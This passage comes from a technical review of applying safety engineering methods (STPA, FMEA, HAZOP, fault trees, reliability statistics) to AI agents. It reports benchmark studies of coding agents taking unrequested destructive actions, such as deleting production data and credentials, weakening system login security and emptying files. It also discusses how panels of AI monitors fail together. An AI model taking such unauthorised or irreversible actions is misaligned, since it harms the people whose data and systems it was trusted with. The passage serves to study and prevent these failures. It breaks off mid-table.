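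The other method looks at how safeguards can weaken through ordinary use. For example, permission exceptions accumulate, and a monitor tuned to one model may work poorly on its successor. Reviewers may also read an agent's explanation before its code, then check whether the code matches the explanation instead of judging it independently. An engineer at the booking company who first read "unused staging copy" would probably look at the volume less critically.

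Carlucci and colleagues present all of these as possible problems and did not confirm any of them inside a company. They also did not rank the problems, because public information is not enough to reliably estimate how likely or severe they are.

### Google's experience

The best-documented use of STPA on ordinary software is at Google, which first tried it in 2020. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a two-engineer pilot study there on the reliability of a service as evidence that a modest effort can produce useful results early.

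Google's engineers use a 2021 outage to explain STPA in an article published by the computing association USENIX. Google gives its internal services quotas of computing resources, and a program called the rightsizer lowers the quota of any service that consistently uses less than its share. That year, the rightsizer received a wrong figure for an important service and calculated a quota far below what the service needed.

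The system waited several weeks before applying the new quota so that someone could step in, but it sent no notice of the pending change. The cut took effect, and a significant outage followed. The booking company could make the same mistake if its provider introduced a waiting period before deletion and sent the only notice to the agent.

The engineers do not say whether they analysed the rightsizer before or after this outage. *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) describes a Google Maps case in which the timing is clearer. A system received lists of closed roads from an outside supplier, compared each new list with the previous one, and sent only the differences to Google Maps.

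Suppose 25th Street closes, and the update fails to reach the map. The system compares the next list of closures with the previous one, finds 25th Street on both, and never resends the update. Drivers still see an open road. Every component worked as designed, but the design lacked feedback from the map, so the system treated the map as matching the last list when it didn't. Klein and colleagues say they found and fixed the flaw before it caused an incident.

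The USENIX article reports that such analyses have taken "engineer-weeks" each and uncovered hundreds of scenarios in some of Google's most complex systems. For the road-closure system, a slide by Klein and colleagues compares 26 hours of engineering work at the design stage with months for defects found in production. It is unclear from the slide whether the 26 hours cover the analysis, the repair or both.

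These results are encouraging, but they come from engineers who promote STPA inside the company. Finding a scenario doesn't show that an outage was prevented, and nobody has shown how many of the flaws an ordinary design review would have found. Leveson and Thomas, who also advocate STPA, make the stronger claim that in every comparison it found all the scenarios that older methods found, plus many more, at a much lower cost. The two Google systems are also conventional software, whose decision rules engineers can read, so the results are weaker evidence of how well STPA works for a language model.

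### Effort and judgement

STPA takes time to learn. Holthaus reports that engineers need a good deal of theory and then guidance from someone with experience. In a two-day workshop, participants struggled to choose the right level of detail for their control structures. When Google offered a three-day version, only about half of those who registered came, and most attendees did not go on to analyse their own systems. Google's *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein* describes efforts to make the method more practical for commercial software.

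The work also grows with the number of commands. An agent with 20 commands needs 80 checks for the four types alone, and a single check can produce several unsafe actions, each with several scenarios.

A small company does not have to do all of this at once. The booking company could start with its worst loss and the one command most likely to cause it, as in the example above. Holthaus says a typical control structure at Google has only 10 to 15 boxes, and even four can be enough for a useful analysis.

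STPA's results also depend on the analyst. Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts could draw a different control structure from the same documents and identify different hazards. They argue that STPA makes the analyst's judgements easy to inspect, although it cannot remove them.

Leveson and Thomas say that the four types of unsafe control action are provably complete. That is true of the types, but analysts still have to think of the contexts. If nobody on the booking company's team knew where the backups were, the table would have no UCA-3. The team should therefore include someone who runs the system every day, and a second person should check the diagram for missing parts.

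### Agents with no fixed task

Engineers can list the situations a brake controller will face because it has one job. A general-purpose agent might tidy files and negotiate a refund on the same day. Doshi and colleagues concede that precise safety requirements are hard to write for such an agent, and they limit their proposal to agents with a narrow task.

The maintenance agent is somewhere in between, because its job is narrow but its shell can run almost any command. No team could fill in a table for all of them, but it could group them by effects such as erasing data, changing live data, sending data outside the company and spending money. A rule that no command may erase the only usable backup makes sense whatever the engineer has asked for.

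This approach works less well when the danger depends on the request, as it does when removing last year's cancelled bookings. The right deletion and a disastrous one both erase live data, so the team would need a rule that takes the request into account, and it can't write one in advance for every request. STPA is therefore more useful for ruling out a few catastrophic effects than for ensuring that a general-purpose agent does exactly what someone meant.

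### Drafting the analysis with a language model

Much of the work in STPA is filling in tables, so several researchers have given part of it to language models. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help analyse a simple application that recommends hiking trails. They identified 20 groups of people it might affect, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Generating the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than $2. The model then helped merge the hazards into 50, with human supervision.

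Some of the results were useful, and Hong and colleagues say they would not have thought of trails in ecologically sensitive areas without a systematic analysis. But 50 hazards is far more than the seven to ten that Leveson and Thomas recommend, and some of them are not hazards in the handbook's sense. One is that the system lacks a central dashboard, which is a proposed solution written as a problem. Hong and colleagues took only three of the 50 forward to the design stage, so the model saved time on drafting, but people still had to do a lot of sorting.

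Language models also introduce errors. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) warn in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* that tools built on them can cite safety standards that don't exist and write constraints too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe". Many of these tools also keep no record of which prompt and model version produced each entry.

Tetteh and colleagues built a tool to reduce these problems. It creates a blank space for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action, and the model must fill in the space or explain why the combination does not apply. This stops the model from skipping a combination, though it can still fill in a space badly. The tool then checks for vague wording and unverified standards, and won't produce a PDF or email the report until someone fixes the errors or gives a written reason for ignoring them.

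The researchers also had the tool analyse itself, to see whether it would arrive at the 29 safety principles they had set for it. A pair of models that included Claude Opus 4.8 recovered 26 of them and a weaker pair recovered 15, so the quality of a draft depends heavily on the model. Tetteh and colleagues were testing their own tool, and they report that one promising early result disappeared when they repeated the experiment under fixed settings.

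Carlucci and colleagues also used language models to suggest loss scenarios and group them. They warn that this can skew which scenarios people consider, and they treat the output as a list of candidates. An engineer at the booking company would have to check such a list against the cloud account itself, because the description given to the model might include the fact that backups run every night but not that they are on the production volume.

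## Can the risk of an accident be quantified?

STPA gives a team a list of ways to lose data, but it doesn't show which ones to fix first. Many industries settle this by estimating how often each accident happens and how much it costs. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, give the usual formula for the total risk per year:

*R* = Σ *fᵢ cᵢ*

Here *fᵢ* is the number of times a year that accident *i* happens, and *cᵢ* is the cost each time. An accident that costs $100,000 and happens once in ten years adds $10,000 a year. A company can often make a reasonable guess at the cost of losing its data. The frequency is harder to estimate, because incident reports leave out sessions where nothing went wrong.

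### FMEA and its priority number

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the method behind Microsoft's 2025 taxonomy, uses scores instead of measured frequencies. A team lists how each part of the system could fail, scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection, and multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number. A high detection score means the failure is hard to catch.

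Here are two rows for the maintenance agent, with invented scores.

| Failure | Cause | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes the production volume | Unclear volume name | Hotels permanently lose their bookings | 10 | 2 | 3 | 60 |
| The agent rents a larger server than the job needs | Repeated failures of the same job | A few hundred dollars in extra charges | 3 | 4 | 5 | 60 |

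The two failures both score 60, although one could close the company and the other is a nuisance. This happens because multiplying the scores lets a low occurrence score offset a catastrophic severity score.

The scores are also judgements more than measurements. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), which applies FMEA to radiotherapy, describes them as ordinal quantities that experts assign. A 10 is worse than a 5 but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product of the scores has no fixed meaning. Syed and colleagues similarly warn that the severity ratings in their table of agent failures are their own judgements.

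Teams can also interpret the same scale differently. An engineer might score the deletion 3 for detection because the hotels would complain within minutes. The hospital study *Failure mode and effects analysis-guided digital redesign of the intraoperative frozen-section specimen pathway* instead bases this score on whether staff could catch a failure before it reaches the next step or causes harm. Nobody at the booking company could do that, because the agent runs without approval. A detection score of 9 would raise the priority number to 180.

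Other scoring formulas have similar faults. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives each of an agent's tools a weight, from 0.5 for reading internal data to 5 for an irreversible action such as a wire transfer. If a team adds up the weights, an agent with 40 tools that read internal data scores 20, while one that can only wire money scores 5. The paper replaces the sum with a capped formula that treats the number of tools and their severity separately.

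FMEA can still help a team sort a long list of problems. Boston, Hanson and colleagues used a version of it in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) on an early-stage agent system that checks audit documents. Automatic monitors produced 10,453 findings in 220 runs, and fixed rules sent the 243 most severe to people. The researchers had planned to use probability and exposure too, but they couldn't estimate either from a test system, so they sorted by severity alone.

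The test shows that severity rules can cut the amount of reading, but not that they find the most dangerous problems. Of the 243 findings, 220 came from one monitor reacting to a simulator fault that counted hidden Macintosh files as missing documents. The monitors also could not distinguish runs with deliberately planted errors from clean ones, because the system was already misreading almost every document.

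A team could get ideas for the rows from *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026), which sorts 385 real faults into 34 types with their symptoms and causes. A language model can also suggest rows, but *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review of such tools, found that their estimates of the three scores were inconsistent and needed human checking.

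### HAZOP guide words for a tool call

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) helps a team find failures without scoring them. It is common in process industries such as chemical manufacturing. The team states what one part of the process should do, then uses a fixed set of guide words to imagine how that part could deviate.

Suppose the intention is that the agent sends one call, straight after the engineer's request, that deletes an unused staging volume. Four guide words give these deviations:

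| Guide word | Deviation | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| No | The call never reaches the cloud provider | The staging disk stays full while the agent reports that it has freed space |
| More | The agent deletes every volume with "old" in its name | The company loses volumes that it still needs |
| Other than | The agent deletes the production volume | The hotels lose their bookings and the backups |
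| Late | The call arrives an hour after the request | An engineer has put the volume back into use, and its new data disappears |

HAZOP's guide words overlap with STPA's four types of unsafe control action, and "late" leads to the same retry problem. HAZOP is easier to start, since a team can work through the words for a single tool call in an hour. But it begins with the intended behaviour of that call, so it could miss a danger that already exists before the call, such as backups on the wrong volume.

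The guide word "other than" is also much broader for an agent than for a pipe. In a chemical plant, it might mean that the wrong liquid is flowing, and engineers know which liquids are on the site. An agent with a shell can go wrong in far more ways, so the team would have to group commands by effect, as in STPA.

### A fault tree for the lost bookings

A fault tree starts with an accident and works backwards to the combinations of events that could cause it. It uses the same AND and OR nodes as an attack tree, but its branches are failures and mistakes with probabilities instead of an attacker's options with prices. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), the first large-scale use of fault trees was the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which estimated the chance of a catastrophic failure at a nuclear plant.

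Here is a tree for the booking company, with invented numbers. It assumes that the company has moved its backups to a separate account.

- **A session permanently destroys the hotels' bookings** (AND)
  - The agent makes an unrequested deletion: 1 in 10,000 sessions
  - The deletion reaches production: 1 in 2 of those deletions
  - The backup fails when the company needs it: 1 in 100

The team multiplies the three:

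1/10,000 × 1/2 × 1/100 = 0.5 losses per million sessions

The backups are currently on the production volume, so the deletion destroys them every time. The last number becomes 1, and the result rises to 50 losses per million sessions.

Engineers also look for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that cause the accident. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends using them to choose what to fix. The set contains all three events if the backups are separate, but if they are shared it contains only the deletion and its reaching production, so the company has one fewer layer of protection than it thought.

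The tree is useful even if some of its numbers are wrong. Nobody knows how often the maintenance agent makes an unrequested deletion, and the true rate might be ten times the estimate. Both results would then be ten times higher, but moving the backups would still cut the losses by a factor of 100. That factor depends only on how often the separate backup fails, which the company can test.

### Common-cause failure

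Shared backups are vulnerable to common-cause failure, in which one event defeats several safeguards at once. Multiplying by 1/100 in the tree was valid only because the backup's failure was independent of the deletion.

Moving the backups doesn't guarantee that. Suppose the cloud token also works on the new account, and in 1 of 10 production deletions the agent erases the backups during the same clean-up. The chance that the backup is unavailable is then

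0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109

and the company should expect about 5.5 losses per million sessions, eleven times the earlier figure. Buying a more reliable backup system would hardly help. If the ordinary failure rate fell from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, the total would only fall to about 5. The company would do better to give the backup account a token that the agent can't reach.

Reliability engineers often describe common-cause failures with the beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with its partners. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), it is still the default model in IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic systems.

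The beta factor matters to companies that use several AI models to check one another. Suppose three models review each deletion, and the deletion goes ahead if at least two approve. If each model wrongly approves 5% of bad deletions, independently of the others, only 0.7% of bad deletions will go ahead. But if all three read the same wrong volume label, they may all approve a bad deletion.

*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulated a panel of this kind. The panel failed on 0.4% of unsafe tasks in normal conditions and on 99.6% when its members shared a faulty observation. The researchers built the fault into the simulation, so the figures show how badly a panel can fail but don't measure how often real panels fail.

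Using models from different companies may not solve this. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) cites a finding that nine language models from seven families, acting as judges, were equivalent to roughly two independent votes. It puts the share of common failures this implies at about ten times the 0.5–5% that IEC 61508 expects for diverse electronic systems.

A shared cause of failure can lower or raise the risk of an accident, depending on whether one failure is enough to cause it. Suppose two steps of a job each fail 10% of the time, and the job fails if either step does. If the failures are independent, 19% of jobs fail, but if they always coincide, only 10% do. Now suppose a database and its backup each fail 10% of the time, and the company loses data only if both fail. The risk of loss is 1% if the failures are independent and 10% if they always coincide.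 *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) proves the general result.

### A test of three agents and a vote

The most direct application of these methods to language-model agents is *More Agents, More Reliable?* by Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026). They studied a system that reads a chemical's page on the European Chemicals Agency's website and lists the official hazard warnings. They ran three models on nine chemicals, ten times each, and combined the answers by majority vote. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the official list exactly.

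The team estimated each model's chance of failure, then used the system's failure logic to calculate how well the vote should perform. They counted a system failure whenever two models failed at once and allowed for a small chance that the voting program itself would fail.

| Configuration | Failures observed | Estimated chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | 0 of 90 | 0.05–3.6% |
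| Gemini-2.5-Flash alone | 7 of 87 | 8.2–12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B alone | 30 of 90 | 33.9–37.7% |
| Majority vote, calculated from the models' separate results | – | 3.6–6.2% |
| Majority vote, estimated from its actual answers | 1 of 90 | 1.2–5.0% |

The vote protected the system from its weakest model but was not clearly better than the best model alone, because two weaker models can outvote a stronger one. If the voting program failed 5% of the time, the vote would also lose most of its advantage over the middle model. The two estimates for the vote overlap, which suggests the calculation was reasonable, although both came from the same runs.

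The ranges reflect different starting assumptions, not the uncertainty that comes from testing only nine chemicals. That uncertainty turns out to be much larger.

### What clean tests prove

GPT-5-mini could still fail, even though it has no recorded failures. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the classic statement of this point. Statisticians ask how high the true failure rate could be before seeing no failures would be surprising.

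If the rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the upper limit of a 95% confidence bound:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is called the rule of three. If the booking company ran 10,000 independent sessions without an unrequested deletion, the upper bound would be about 3 in 10,000. An agent with the fault tree's rate of 1 in 10,000 would have a 37% chance of passing the same test.

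To show directly that the agent destroys the bookings no more than 0.5 times per million sessions, the company would need about six million clean sessions. Testing the branches of the tree separately is more practical. For example, restoring its backups 300 times without a failure would support a backup failure rate of at most 1 in 100, again assuming independent trials. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate networks, uses the same rule to plan its tests and estimates that a claim of damage in less than 1% of runs needs a few hundred runs in each condition.

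When a team multiplies several upper bounds, each has a 5% chance of being too low. To be 95% sure that the final figure isn't too low, the team has to set stricter bounds on the branches.

### Why agent sessions don't fit the formula

The rule of three assumes that every session is an independent draw from the same distribution. Agent sessions usually break both parts of this assumption.

Suppose the booking company's 10,000 test sessions consist of 100 tasks, each run 100 times. If the agent handles a task safely once, it will probably do so again, so the repeats add little information. If every repeat had the same outcome as the first run, the company would have only 100 independent trials, and the upper bound would rise from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 100.

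Tunctürk and colleagues had 267 usable answers but only nine chemicals, so the answers were equivalent to somewhere between nine and 267 independent trials. When they repeated the analysis counting each chemical once, the upper estimate for GPT-5-mini rose from 3.6% to 33.5%, and they could no longer distinguish the best model from the vote.

A hidden condition can also raise the risk of many sessions at once. If an engineer gives the production environment a misleading name on Monday, every session that week is more dangerous, and the company can learn little about that danger from a thousand clean sessions the week before.

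*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a hidden condition can matter in tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task with several stages. Suppose an agent passes each of two stages 1% of the time. If the results are independent, it will pass both once in 10,000 tries. If a hidden condition decides whether it passes both or neither, it will pass both once in 100. Testing each stage separately would give the same results in either case.

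The meaning of a clean record also depends on how much progress the agent keeps after a failure. In one of their examples, testers try each of four stages ten times, and the agent fails every time. If each failure sends the agent back to the start, the testers can be 97.5% confident that its total chance of finishing the task stays at or below 1% over at least the first 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the same claim holds for only ten attempts. The maintenance agent is closer to the second case, because its earlier changes remain when a later command fails.

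All of these calculations assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed in real use than when it starts from the points the testers prepared. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the tests don't check this assumption.

The mix of jobs that a system receives, which reliability engineers call its operational profile, also changes. Suppose the maintenance agent makes a harmful deletion in 1 of 100,000 clean-ups but in 1 of 1,000 database moves. If moves are 1% of its work, the overall rate is about 20 per million sessions. If the company starts a large migration and moves rise to 20%, the rate becomes 208 per million, although the agent has not changed.

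The agent has often also changed since it was tested. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that fine-tuning and new releases can change how a model makes decisions. A company that tests its agent in March and receives a new model in April has to decide how much of the old evidence still applies.

Finally, a failure rate covers only the kinds of failure that someone is looking for. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) tries to limit the chance that a system will fail in a way that testers have not yet seen. One of the bounds it compares uses the number of failure types that have appeared exactly once. If there were 12 such types in 3,000 sessions, the estimated chance of seeing a new type in the next session would be roughly 12 in 3,000, or 0.4%.

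The researchers tested their bounds in 1,000 simulated evaluations, each with 3,000 random draws from 4,961 real coding-agent sessions. Because they knew the whole collection, they could calculate the true chance of an unseen failure and compare it with the bounds. But random draws from a fixed collection are independent and come from a stable distribution by design, so the method still needs testing on an agent whose work changes.

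### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Probabilistic risk assessment combines fault trees, frequencies and losses into an estimate of the risk of a whole system. Nuclear and aerospace engineers use it routinely, but researchers disagree about how far it can work for AI.

Gutfraind and Bier consider it impractical to quantify the risk of an accident for systems built on language models. Doing so requires listing everything that could go wrong and giving each entry a probability, and they argue that these systems are too new and complex for that, especially when an attacker can adapt. They suggest starting with general protective strategies that need no probabilities, such as safety margins, several layers of defence, and designs that stop safely when something unexpected happens. They accept that frequencies will become more useful as companies collect data, and may then lead to cheaper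 protection.

Wisakanto and colleagues agree that the classical method doesn't transfer directly to AI. A language model can't be divided into parts with known failure rates, the way a power grid can be divided into generators, lines and breakers. Their method keeps the structure of risk assessment but replaces precise probabilities with broad bands, each covering an order of magnitude. It also requires assessors to write down the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate.

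The objection about dividing up a model is weaker for the booking company's tree, because the tree treats the whole agent as one event and divides up its surroundings, such as permissions and backups, which engineers can test in the usual way. The agent's failure rate can remain a range. If unrequested deletions occur in between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 sessions, the company should expect 5–500 losses per million sessions with shared backups and 0.05–5 with separate ones. Those ranges are very wide, but the company can still conclude that it should move the backups.

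Broader assessments are less settled. Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts, mainly about catastrophic misuse and loss of control, and report that there is no agreement on the state of the art. This matters in Europe because the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for state-of-the-art methods without defining them.

### Should impact or likelihood set priorities?

Microsoft argues that teams running AI systems at massive scale should stop ranking risks by impact multiplied by likelihood. A behaviour that occurs once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day in a global service, so it is a mistake to dismiss it as unlikely. Microsoft recommends prioritising risks by impact and using likelihood to shape the response. Frequent failures need automated controls, but people may be able to handle rare, severe ones.

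This advice corrects a real error, since FMEA's tie at 60 shows that a low likelihood can make a catastrophe rank no higher than a lesser failure. But Microsoft's example still depends on frequency, because it gets from one in a million to thousands a day by multiplying by the number of interactions. The mistake is to judge the risk per interaction instead of the number of accidents per year. At the booking company, which might run 20 sessions a day, a one-in-a-million event would happen about once every 137 years.

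Whether people can handle rare, severe failures, as suggested, also depends on when they step in. If the agent deletes the only copy of the bookings, a person who reviews the incident afterwards can't restore them, so someone would have to review the command before it runs.

Budgets still require frequencies, because a company can't buy every safeguard against its worst loss. Suppose losing the bookings would cost the company $500,000. At 20 sessions a day, the fault tree gives these figures:

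| Set-up | Expected time between losses | Average cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Backups on the production volume | 2.7 years | $182,500 |
| Independent backups | 274 years | $1,825 |

The company is also considering an approval step that would halve the number of unrequested deletions and take up $20,000 of engineers' time a year. With the present backups, it would save about $91,000 a year, well above its cost, but once the company has moved the backups, it would save only about $900 a year. A ranking by impact alone couldn't show this drop, which occurs because both safeguards protect against the same loss.

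The average can also understate how much prevention is worth. If losing the bookings once would bankrupt the company, it would have no later years over which to spread the cost, and it might reasonably pay far more than $1,825 a year to avoid the risk. The calculation is also no more reliable than the deletion rate it uses.

Touzet and colleagues favour quantification because it helps people compare risks and weigh them against benefits, but they warn that readers tend to trust numbers that look precise. All five sectors they studied, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, combine estimates with firm requirements for unacceptable events. The booking company could likewise require that the agent can never reach the last usable backup, whatever the estimated risk, and use rough frequency estimates to decide how much to spend on reducing other risks.

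## How are accidental destructive actions tested for?

The rate of unrequested deletions was the weakest estimate in the booking company's fault tree. Testing can provide a better one because testers count the runs that go well as well as those that go badly. They give an agent a harmless job in an environment where a mistake could do damage, then check what it did. Published tests report rates from under 1% of runs to over 90%. Much of that spread comes from how the researchers chose the jobs and what they counted as going too far.

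### ToolEmu's emulated sandbox

In 2023, Ruan and colleagues built ToolEmu, an early test that runs an agent in an emulated sandbox, a closed-off environment where it can do no real damage. When the agent calls a tool, a language model writes the reply that the tool might have given, so researchers can test an agent with dangerous tools without building the tools.

*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites ToolEmu for harm from underspecified instructions, which leave out a requirement or a safety limit. At the booking company, "Clear out the old volumes" would be an example. Qu and colleagues instead group ToolEmu with tests that rely on adversarial inputs, because they count risky tools as adversarial inputs. The first description fits accidental harm better, since a tool can be dangerous with no attacker present.

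An emulator can also be wrong about a tool. For example, it might keep the backups when an agent deletes a volume on Railway, although Railway deletes them too. Most of the newer tests run real commands on files that nobody needs.

### OverEager-Bench

OverEager-Bench, which Qu and colleagues published in May 2026, has 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. It tests four coding agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenHands. Each agent ran with several language models, since developers can connect these products to other companies' models.

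The benchmark uses the definition given earlier: an action is overeager if the request did not authorise it and it either changes the state of the system or reads sensitive data. The state of the system includes files, running programs and network connections. Before the test, the researchers list the places that hold sensitive data, such as SSH keys and command history. An agent is not overeager if it considers deleting a file but doesn't, or if it reads an ordinary file it did not need.

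In the clean-up task described earlier, the three products that deleted the only copy of some production credentials also removed the rubbish, so they would have passed a benchmark that measured only task completion.

Qu and colleagues started with 101 expert-written scenarios covering 24 kinds of overeager action. They produced five variants of each, varying the style of the request, the files, the distractions, the traps and how clearly the request set limits. They checked each variant by comparing cautious, moderate and aggressive scripted sequences of commands, and kept it only if the cautious script set off fewer traps than the aggressive one. This ensures that an agent can finish every task safely. The check was easy to pass, since they rejected only five variants, all of them duplicates. One of the 24 kinds is obeying injected instructions, so a small part of the benchmark deals with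 attacks.

The audit of each run has three sources:

- **Shell commands.** Substitute versions of commands such as "rm" (delete) and "curl" (send or fetch data) record each use.
- **Internal tools.** Coding agents have their own tools for reading and editing files, which bypass the shell. The audit takes these actions from the product's official event log.
- **Files.** The program records the state of the folder before and after the run, then compares the two.

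The researchers then use fixed rules, rather than a language model, to judge whether the agent set off a trap. They can apply new rules to old records without running the agents again.

Two people checked the rules on 50 runs. They agreed with 19 of the 25 runs that the rules had flagged as overeager, and the rules caught every run that the people had flagged. All six false alarms came from scenarios about race conditions, in which a file can change after an agent checks it but before the agent uses it. There were only 15 such scenarios, so they distort the overall figures slightly. In a repeat of the benchmark, leaving them out would lower Claude Code's rate from 12.4% to about 10.5%.

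The results also differ by kind of action. In the same repeat, 12.8% of Gemini CLI's runs on data-destruction scenarios were overeager, compared with none of Claude Code's. No product set off a trap in the scenarios built around similar names, which are the closest to the maintenance agent's mistake. This is not reassuring, because Qu and colleagues attribute the kinds of action that never appeared to gaps in the audit. For example, the audit may not record changes that an agent sends to a remote service, which is how the maintenance agent would delete a cloud volume.

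### The effect of stating the scope

To test whether agents work out their limits for themselves, Qu and colleagues prepared 76 scenarios in two versions, which differed only in whether the request stated what the agent was authorised to do. They ran both versions in Claude Code with three models.

| Model in Claude Code | Scope stated | Scope not stated |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
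| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The best-known result, a rise from 0.0% to 17.1%, came from a model made by Zhipu AI. The rise was smaller with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, but still statistically significant. Qu and colleagues conclude that a benchmark that spells out the limits measures whether agents can follow a list of limits, which users rarely write.

The effect of stating the scope almost disappeared in the main benchmark of 500 scenarios. Claude Code with GLM-4.6 was overeager in 14.4% of runs with no statement of scope, and an explicit statement lowered the rate by only 2.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The larger effect came from 76 scenarios that the researchers chose by hand to isolate this one factor, and they describe it as an upper bound. In the main benchmark, the files, distractions and traps varied too. Results from the smaller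 set were also unstable. With MiniMax-M2.7 and no stated scope, the overeager rate was 21.1% in one round of runs and 6.6% in a second.

A team can conclude that a clear statement of scope, such as the booking company's rule about staging, sometimes prevents overeager actions, but not that it will prevent most of them.

### Do some products go too far more often?

Across the three models that all four products shared, rates were 5.4–27.7% for Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and 0.2–4.5% for OpenHands, which asks before continuing. Asking did not seem to reduce the number of tasks OpenHands completed. It finished 74.8% of them, compared with 69.9–73.5% for the others, although its figures leave out runs that timed out.

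An agent can be overeager less often and still do more serious damage. Claude Code was overeager more than twice as often with Sonnet 4.6 as with GLM-4.6, but it set off 14 critical traps with Sonnet and 39 with GLM.

Several of the same researchers then built SNARE, which tests the four products with five models each. Qu and colleagues found overeager behaviour in 19.51% of 10,000 runs. The rate ranged from 4.8% for Gemini CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex to 57.2% for OpenHands with GLM-5. In both benchmarks, the choice of product mattered more than the choice of model. In SNARE, the product accounted for 56% of the explained variation, the model for 21%, and particular combinations of the two for 23%.

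But the benchmarks disagree about which product is riskiest. The table compares them with the same model, Sonnet 4.6.

| Product | OverEager-Bench | SNARE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 19.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 11.2% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 11.0% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 42.8% |

OpenHands goes from safest to least safe. The main reason may be that SNARE has an extra rule that counts a run as overeager if any file appears or disappears unexpectedly, even one the user would have accepted. Qu and colleagues think the older rules missed real changes. OpenHands may also leave more working files behind, and a combined rate cannot separate the two explanations.

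SNARE also puts pressure on the agent. Before each run, a program adds one or two nudges, such as a claim that a demo starts in five minutes, a note that the request comes from the chief technology officer, or a file containing a tempting password. One nudge invites the agent to clean up anything else it likes, but the traps stay the same, so SNARE can count a deletion as unauthorised even though the user has arguably just allowed it. Of the 26 scenarios that caught at least 80% of the combinations that ran them, six were labelled as giving explicit permission.

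Another of those 26 involved similar names, and all 19 combinations that ran it failed. OverEager-Bench had found no failures in scenarios of this type. A team that read only one benchmark could therefore misjudge the maintenance agent's most likely mistake.

SNARE also uses a method called Thompson sampling to send more runs to scenarios that have already produced overeager behaviour. For each combination of action type and form of permission, it stores a Beta(α, β) distribution as its estimate of how often runs are overeager. Each distribution starts at Beta(1, 1), then gains 1 in α after an overeager run or 1 in β after a clean one. Before each batch, SNARE draws a random value from every distribution and favours the combinations with the highest values. It also guarantees each action type at least 15 runs, which uses 360 of the 500 runs for each product and model. The rate of overeager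 runs did not rise as testing went on, so Thompson sampling probably explains less of the difference from OverEager-Bench than the extra rule and the nudges do.

### Rewording a task until it causes harm

Jones and colleagues' method, AutoElicit, starts with ordinary computer tasks and searches for harmless-looking wordings that lead to damage. A language model first proposes a plausible harm and a small change to the instruction, such as leaving out a detail or giving the agent more freedom to decide. The agent carries out the new instruction, other models examine what it did, and the program revises the wording. This repeats for up to ten rounds, and models check that each version still sounds like something an honest user would write.

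In one case, the user wanted a restricted account on a computer that people log in to remotely. The agent changed the login settings for the whole system to allow passwords, which made the computer easier to break into.

Jones and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5 only on tasks that had caused no harm in five runs with the original wording. The search found harm for up to 72.5% of its starting points on operating-system tasks and up to 60.8% on tasks involving several applications. For Claude Opus 4.5, a more capable model, the rates were 85.0% and 86.7%, but the sample was smaller and the researchers did not filter it in the same way.

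Human reviewers checked a sample of the harms that the automatic judges had reported and confirmed about 80% of them. Jones and colleagues tried 117 confirmed wordings on seven other agents, running each wording three times per agent. Each agent caused harm at least once with 35–54% of the wordings. The wordings therefore expose weaknesses that many agents share. For instance, vague requests to clean up led agents to delete too much.

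*VERIHARM-BENCH* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar search but also requires the agent to complete the task. The researchers started with 200 shell tasks that already had tests for a correct result. A language model reworded each task and wrote a second test to detect one specific harm. If an agent passed the first test and also caused the harm, the researchers kept the task as a candidate. From 1,046 candidates, they selected the 150 that two language models rated most highly.

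In one task, an agent has to write a script that adds the contents of one file to another and still works if someone runs it twice. Chen and colleagues added a requirement that the script not copy the same content again. The agent met this requirement by emptying the source file, so the merged file was correct but the source file's contents were lost.

They then tested four newer agents that had played no part in building the benchmark.

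| Agent | Finished the task | Finished but caused the harm | Finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|
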